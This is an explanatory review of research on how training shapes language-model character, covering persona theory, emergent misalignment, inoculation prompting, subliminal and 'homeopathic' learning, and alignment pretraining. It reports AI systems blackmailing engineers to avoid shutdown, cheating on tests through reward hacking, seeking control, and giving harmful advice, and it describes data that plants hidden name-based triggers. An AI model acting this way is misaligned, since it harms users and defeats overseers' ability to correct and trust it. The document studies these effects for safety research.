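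Learning from human writing could explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported having run code on its own laptop. It is hard to see why any developer would have rewarded these statements, but they are what a human shopkeeper or programmer might write.

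The characters a model learns from human writing also include machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. This is the standard example of a runaway AI's goal in writing about AI risk, and Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

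A model can learn about its character from plain description. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When they told the model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German.

### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues also discuss the stricter idea that fine-tuning works roughly like conditioning, which means using Bayes' rule to revise probabilities given new evidence. For example, the network might start with three guesses about the Assistant, and then be trained on an example in which the Assistant writes unsafe code that nobody asked for.

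| The Assistant is | Probability before | Chance of writing unsafe code unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

We calculate the fourth column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance beside it, which gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018, and then dividing each result by their total, 0.051. A malicious Assistant was very unlikely at first, but after one example its probability is about one in three. A second example makes it the most likely of the three, because a malicious character is three times as likely to write unsafe code as a careless one.

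If the user had asked for unsafe code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and all three characters would have supplied it equally often, each starting probability would be multiplied by the same number, and their relative sizes would not change. Identical code is therefore evidence of bad character only when the user didn't request it. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They also use it to explain inoculation prompting, which prevents the spread by having the training prompts request the behaviour.

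When Marks and colleagues posted the theory on a forum, one reader objected that it could explain any result after the fact. Most unsafe code comes from careless programmers, and very few programmers are malicious, so if the training had left the model harmless, the theory's supporters could have said they expected this. Marks replied that the flaws in the data look deliberate, and that the theory predicts only that the model will be more malicious than it was before the training.

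The arithmetic partly supports his reply. If the malicious character starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.02, with the difference going to the careful one, a single example raises it only to about 0.003. That is still about a 27-fold increase, and the probability will rise from any starting value as long as malicious characters are more likely to write such code than the three characters are on average. So we can use the theory to predict the direction of a change, but to predict its size we would need the network's actual starting probabilities, which nobody can simply look up.

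Taken literally, the stricter idea also predicts more malicious behaviour than we see. With the numbers in the table, ten examples would raise the network's probability that the Assistant is malicious to almost 1. Real training uses far more examples, yet Marks notes that the models in question still behave maliciously only rarely. Unlike Bayes' rule, gradient descent moves a network by an amount that depends partly on a step size the developer chose. Another reader suggested that the amount also depends on how close the new character is to the old one in the network's parameters.

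### Features that the Assistant shares with other characters

If post-training selects a character that already exists, the network should use the same internal states for the Assistant as for people in stories. Researchers can look for such states with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into separate features, each active on only a few inputs. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a base model usually works on the post-trained version too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning.

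One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet becomes active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about a character who faces one. Another, in Claude Opus 4.5, becomes active both when the model leaves out something it knows and when a character in a story hides their feelings. When researchers artificially activate features for secrecy or sarcasm, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that small classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of models trained to follow instructions.

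This evidence may be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that people may find features from pre-training easier to interpret than those from post-training, in which case researchers will mostly find features from pre-training. Pierucci and colleagues made the same complaint about searches for human concepts in general. Post-training does add some features, many of them related to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these added features made up less than 1% of the total, though a small share of features could still matter a great deal.

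### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool in 2025. To find the persona vector for a trait such as evil, researchers prompt a model to answer some questions cruelly and then harmlessly. They record the activations in one layer during each answer and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(cruel) − average(harmless)

If the layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) in cruel answers and (1, 2) in harmless ones, the vector would be (4, 0). Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers a new question should make the answer crueller. Subtracting it should suppress the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests doing this to undo unwanted effects of fine-tuning.

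In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the vectors of four traits in 17 versions of the openly available model OLMo-3, saved at different points in its pre-training. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex, who meant to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

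Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, and they may have formed sooner, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The evil trait reached full strength very early, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end.

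The steering result is stronger evidence than the early appearance, because any network that predicts text well has to distinguish cruel passages from kind ones, whether or not the distinction later affects an assistant's conduct. But the steering effects were modest. In one set of tests, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. On a second model, Apertus, evil vectors taken from before the 13-trillionth training token had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The study also covers only single traits, while a persona combines many.

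### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters by having three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hive, and averaging each model's activations for each role. They calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and tricksters, to sober professional ones, such as analysts and evaluators. The model's normal Assistant character was almost at the professional end.

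Researchers took this axis from two finished assistants and used it to steer the corresponding base models, to find out where it came from. When the base models completed the phrase "My job is to", steering them towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis seems to have represented helpful humans before post-training, which then added other associations, such as being an AI.

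In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, so anyone forecasting an assistant's behaviour needs to know about the conversation as well as the training.

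Drift from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely, but the character the model drifted toward also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations within the Assistant's usual range, harmful responses to prompts that assigned the model a dangerous persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on their tests. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character.

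### The coin-flip test

One result is hard to explain if post-training only selects a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who proposes to flip a coin. The user asks the assistant to solve a puzzle about dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before saying how the coin landed, and the model has to continue the user's words.

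The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

The character of the person who must act on a coin flip doesn't affect how the coin lands, so a network that merely predicted text about a well-behaved Assistant should still have expected heads half the time. Post-training had changed what the network wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant. This is one reason Marks and colleagues consider the strict conditioning view too strong. The Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. The network may also have learned to expect situations to turn out as the Assistant would like, or it may have acquired preferences of its own.

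### Behaviour that fits less well

Language models make mistakes that few people would make. Some have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, though reading them would make no human character more compliant.

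Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the network to a novelist. If a character claims that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would have nothing to do with portraying the character only if the novelist had some other purpose, such as hiding a coded message in the numbers. They think most of the strange mistakes happen because the network, like a novelist who doesn't know better, tries to portray a sensible Assistant and fails.

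That is plausible for each case, but the same reply would explain almost any strange behaviour, which makes the theory harder to test. It also helps a forecaster little, because if a string of gibberish makes an assistant give out dangerous instructions, the danger is the same whether the fault was in the character or in the network's portrayal of it.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models also chose differently from people when both set their own goals. Instructing the models to act like human participants made little difference. The gap remained when invented words replaced the names of the goals and actions, so it didn't depend on what the words meant. If human-like goals came with human-like concepts, as Clark hoped, the instruction should have narrowed the gap more.

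Readers of the forum post also argued about how much training on human data makes a model resemble people. One bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writing would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. Both models would write a whole program in one pass without getting tired or bored, and both would start each session with no memory of the last. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models resemble one another more than they resemble people, which is consistent with this bet.

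Another reader replied that the two models would have learned the same chemistry but different morals. A model trained on human writing can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, while one trained on the aliens' writing would know nothing about people. These positions are compatible, because how a machine works may depend mostly on its design, while what it considers cruel or fair may depend mostly on whose writing it learned from. Clark's prediction requires only that the second claim be true of values, but anyone predicting an assistant's conduct needs to know about both its design and its training.

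### From shoggoth to operating system

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour. They describe a range of views on what else might direct that behaviour. One is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which a popular internet drawing shows wearing a smiling mask.

| View | What might direct the assistant besides its character |
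|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism switches between characters, and the switching serves a goal that none of them has |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character plays the Assistant and distorts the part for its own ends |
| Narrative | The network continues a story in which the Assistant goes wrong, although the Assistant never plans to |
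| Operating system | Nothing, because the network runs the character much as a computer runs a program |

The router view is the least familiar. Suppose developers train an assistant to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Either would mislead users, but in the second case no character has lied, so a researcher looking for signs of lying inside the network might find none.

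What models write outside dialogues is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, on which the network is a creature with its own goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file. A creature with its own goals would presumably pursue them there too. The coin-flip test is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, on which the network remains a pure predictor. Most views between these two are still possible.

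Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has. The second is that gradient descent can easily fit the training examples by adapting an existing character, since the examples consist largely of a helpful person's side of a conversation. They compare this to the way natural selection produced the forelimbs of bats and whales by modifying bones their common ancestor already had.

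### Heavier training and unfamiliar senses

Both reasons could weaken. AlphaZero started from random parameters, with no characters to draw on, and learned to pursue victory at chess, so reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour from nothing. The more reinforcement learning developers use, the more opportunity it has to do the same in a language model. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much post-training adds today. One study found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar methods of encryption, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

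The second worry is about AIs that sense and do things people don't. Marks and colleagues imagine an AI that reads industrial sensors or genetic data, or directly runs equipment in hundreds of distant factories. No person in its training data has perceived or done such things, so playing a person would help it less, and training might produce something other than a human-like character. This is a narrower form of Uexküll's point. The warehouse robot's radio tags contain no human writing, so they don't supply characters as a language model's tokens do.

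In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that the less human a machine's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case.

There are also reasons to expect the persona model to last. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues didn't find that the persona model became worse at predicting behaviour. Text about earlier assistants also enters the training data of later ones, so a future network may have an existing AI character to adapt, even for work that no human does.

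A character could also keep its name but change in substance. In the forum discussion, one reader pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy training on difficult tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant. It comes to treat convenient phrasing as not really dishonest, and then to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. Marks suggested that the result would be related to the original Assistant as one mammal's forelimb is to another's, and the reader agreed. Despite that relationship, someone who knew only the original Assistant might not be able to predict how the changed one would behave.

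### Pachocki's objection

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised the same concern in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process from human intelligence, so we can't assume it follows human principles or extends them to new cases as a person would.

Pachocki describes two ways developers currently try to give models good values. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other way is to draw on pre-training, and he cites the persona selection model here. He writes that this approach is not robust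 to "further optimization pressure". A model may start with well-meaning thoughts, but enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to twist those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective.

Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example, but he gives no details. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more willing to break promises during a training run, which offers some support. But that run included no safety training, so we can't tell from it whether a well-established character would have resisted the change.

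The failure he describes is also less alien than his title suggests. People under pressure to get results often talk themselves into things, and human writing is full of examples. A forecaster who thought of the model as an ambitious employee might well have expected this failure, but couldn't have used that comparison to work out how much pressure would make a given model abandon its scruples, or what excuses it would make.

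Pachocki writes that "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers being able to check a model's behaviour arguably more important, for now, than the methods used to train it. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at controlling what they write.

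## How well the effects of training have been foreseen

Developers would not need the theory that Pachocki finds missing if they could read a set of training examples and predict what a model would learn from it. Fine-tuning experiments test whether people can do this. Researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, which anyone can read in advance, and then ask it questions on other subjects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues write in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by the results.

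### Insecure code

The best-known surprise came in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to programming requests. In every example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw the user hadn't asked for, without warning them. Someone who read these examples would expect the trained model to write unsafe code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

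They also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes. Models that learned from secure code did not change in this way. Models that learned from insecure code apparently did not either when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The harm therefore seemed to come from flaws the user had not requested, not from the code alone.

Researchers proposed explanations after the discovery. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the assistant's character, while other researchers argue that a general tendency to misbehave fits the examples more easily than a narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the question is still open, because each explanation is based on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can test one against another. It also reports that the kind of misbehaviour depends on the data. Models trained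 on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations.

A later result is harder to explain by the content of the training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the unpopular tastes with malice, but few people would have made that connection before seeing the result.

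Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can also remain even when standard tests don't detect it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

They saw the same pattern when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for answers requested as Python code was still 22.3%.

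### Asking for the bad behaviour

The teaching control pointed to a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove the instruction after training. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 without such an instruction on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, it learned both habits. When they began each training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

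This may be because the instruction leaves less loss for training to reduce. Suppose the model would normally give a Spanish word a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and training changes the parameters to reduce it. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, so training has little left to change.

This explanation led to testable predictions. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character named Alice answers in capitals and one named Bob answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied instructions such as one to write code that merely passes the tests. They found that the more strongly an instruction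 brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it prevented that behaviour afterwards. A developer can therefore compare instructions without doing a training run for each.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, and the model still learned to write it but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

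But inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the teaching control, which had seemed safe, and found substantial misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose. Other inoculated models misbehaved again when given innocent instructions similar in form to the training prompt, and when given some with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that more misbehaviour returned the closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training prompt. Comparing activations predicted the results better than comparing the wording did.

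### Cheating on tests

Insecure code is an artificial data set, but developers produce something similar by accident when a model learns to earn its reward by cheating. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model on synthetic documents and on real coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways too. Further training on human feedback left some of the misalignment in place, but only in certain contexts. Telling the model that cheating was allowed largely kept it from becoming misaligned in other ways, and Anthropic has used such instructions in training its own models.

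By then, the insecure-code results had given researchers a reason to expect this, but the same expectation would have been wrong in a similar case. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in new tasks, but it did not become misaligned more broadly. The synthetic documents, the choice of model or the choice of tasks may account for the difference. Someone who knew only that a model would learn to cheat could not have predicted whether it would also become more broadly misaligned.

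### Old names for birds

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. Each training example was a request to name a kind of bird, with one of these names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", as the answer. The fine-tuned model then answered questions about other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

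This is easy to understand in hindsight, since most people who used those names lived then. But a reader could equally have predicted that the model would learn some old bird names and nothing else. That would have been closer to the truth for many models, as Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in models with openly available parameters. The examples fit both outcomes, so the forecast depends on the particular model's inductive bias.

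### Numbers that pass on a preference

In all these cases, a person can at least see something in the data that is related to what the model learned. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, there is nothing for a person to see. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
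2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student's answers often express a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. They generally found no transfer when teacher and student had started from different parameters.

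Along with the experiments they gave a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same parameters, and that training in some trait then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which the network's outputs on the number prompts change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

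s = α × Jᵀ(JΔ)

where α sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student is following the teacher, we multiply the two movements together:

s · Δ = α × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs at all. The prompts don't have to be related to the trait.

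For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and its output on number prompts is the first minus the second. If learning to love cats changed the teacher's parameters by (3, 1), its output changed by 3 − 1 = 2. To match that output, gradient descent moves the student's parameters in proportion to (2, −2). The second parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the student still moves partly in the teacher's direction overall, because the dot product of the two changes, 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4, is positive. A network with different parameters would have a different J, so training on the same numbers could move it in a direction that has nothing to do with cats.

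### Testing the theorem

The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore measured the effects of a whole training run, using a small network that Cloud and colleagues had also studied. The network has ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same initial parameters, saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

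Over 100 runs, the trained student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, though it had never been shown one. Guessing would give 10%. The training steps that made it imitate the teacher also tended to improve its digit recognition, but only very slightly. The two directions agreed on about 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from each step, the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem causes the transfer, at least in this network.

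Later work has qualified the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open language models with public training histories, so they could vary one part of the history at a time. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia models and, in the last row, for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

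| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unlike models is therefore possible but usually weak. Some of it may depend simply on how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies. These kept 40–92% of the effect for Pythia models and 5–36% for OLMo models. But in earlier experiments, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) discusses, shuffling the numbers in each reply destroyed the signal.

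The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". Up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves under the same instruction, but only about 1% did when the instruction called the model Qwen. They found no transfer when training adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, which is often used to save computing power. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result, and also finds no transfer with the simplest form of gradient descent. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect under both conditions in a small Pythia model, so it is unsettled whether these conditions prevent it.

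Network design also affects how much of a hidden fault passes from teacher to student. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave teacher networks a hidden fault in telling trousers from sandals, then trained student networks to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. Convolutional networks passed on almost none of the fault, while a small network of a simpler type passed on about 41%. Zhang and Chen also calculated, from the teacher's parameters, how much of the hidden change showed in the visible answers. Ranking the designs by this calculation gave the same order as ranking them by how much of the fault they passed on.

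Subliminal learning is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn from its data in a way no human would expect. It is a stronger example than the hidden features in photographs that Ilyas and colleagues studied, because those features help any network classify real objects, while the number lists pass on a trait mainly to near copies of the network that generated them. The resulting preference for cats is quite ordinary, though. A forecaster would learn a good deal from finding out which network generated the lists, since reading them reveals nothing. If it was a copy of the network being trained, the safe assumption is that any of its traits might be passed on, including ones nobody has noticed.

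### Harmless apart, harmful together

A developer who doubts a batch of data might test it by training a model on that batch alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can give false reassurance. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on all the lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

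Clean data strengthened the effect of the bird names in much the same way. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael before 600 requests with archaic answers and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model answered Michael in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 requests from other users, with answers that used current bird names, it did so 71.9% of the time. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers found it lenient. An image classifier behaved similarly when some mislabelled digits had a white patch in the corner, so the effect doesn't depend on language.

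Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation for why diluting bad data with clean examples does not always weaken its effect, contrary to what people usually expect. They suggest that the problem is the same as with the red, heavy parcels. In the suspect examples, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. The model learns to link the influence to the task, which is the stronger feature, so the influence does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In goal misgeneralisation, examples that separate two features usually help the learner find the goal its trainers meant, but here they lead it to a trigger that the trainers may not know about.

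Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share of the trait that reaches ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

Here n is the number of suspect examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and n = 5,000, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The constants were chosen for illustration after the results were known, so the agreement with the observed 0% and 72% is not a successful forecast. The formula fits the general pattern, including the finding that unrelated clean data has much less effect. It doesn't explain why enough suspect examples can sometimes pass on the trait by themselves.

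### Scoring data before training

Researchers can also examine how a data set affects a model's internal states before they train on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues do this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as cruelty. They measure how far the replies in the training data lie along a vector on average, then subtract the average for the model's own replies to the same prompts. The result is called the projection difference. If the training replies lie much further towards cruelty than the model's own, training on them should make the model crueller.

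According to VentureBeat, this score is highly predictive of how a model's behaviour shifts after training, and The Decoder reports that it can flag problem data before training begins. This is a real forecast based on the model's own representation of the data instead of a human reader's, but someone has to name the trait first. A developer who checked the bird names for cruelty and flattery would have had no reason to check them for anything to do with the nineteenth century. A score for one batch of data may also miss effects that appear only when that batch is mixed with other data.

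Internal states can also help with finer predictions. Models with emergent misalignment answer some questions badly much more often than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

### Stories about AI

Before anyone had tested it properly, several writers had suggested that an assistant's character comes partly from the text about AI in a model's training data, so changing that text should change the character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI, and then gave each model scenarios in which an AI could choose a good action or a tempting bad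 one.

| Material about AI in pre-training | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with the usual material. Contrary to the forecast, the model that had read extra documents about bad AIs did better after post-training than the one that had not.

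OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI added the documents after pre-training, then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In more realistic conversations, good and bad documents gave similar results on most tests. When the model carried out tasks as an agent, neither kind made a clear difference. OpenAI used fewer documents and added them later in training, so its results don't contradict those of Tice and colleagues. Together, the two experiments suggest that the forecast is right in situations similar to the training data and becomes less reliable as situations differ more from it.

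### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic's researchers have recorded which results they expected from their work on Claude, which is rare. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried the obvious fix of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. To their surprise, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

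They then kept the same kind of dilemma but used replies in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Next they used conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for advice. These looked much less like the tests, but they worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times larger. The model trained on them also did best in a broader audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles.

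Kutasov and colleagues hypothesised from these results that teaching reasons works better than showing good actions. They therefore predicted that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, would reduce misbehaviour even though this material resembles none of the tests. The largest set of such documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in their experiments. They can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations for this purpose.

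Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of the company's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations far from those dilemmas much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. The advice conversations are an exception, but the researchers found them by trying many data sets and could not have picked out the successful one by reading it.

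### Forecasting side effects

Hunter and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how well people can predict such results. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, honesty and power-seeking, and trained three models to show more of each trait, one at a time. After each training run, they measured the change in the other 23 traits. They then compared several ways to forecast these side effects. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that a forecast ranked all the side effects correctly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance.

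| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The average side effect of fine-tuning this model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Simply instructing this model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

Inexpensive trial runs predicted the effects of training much better than Claude did by reasoning, even though Claude could read the definitions of the traits and the test questions. Some side effects would worry a developer. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is conscious made it more inclined to protect itself.

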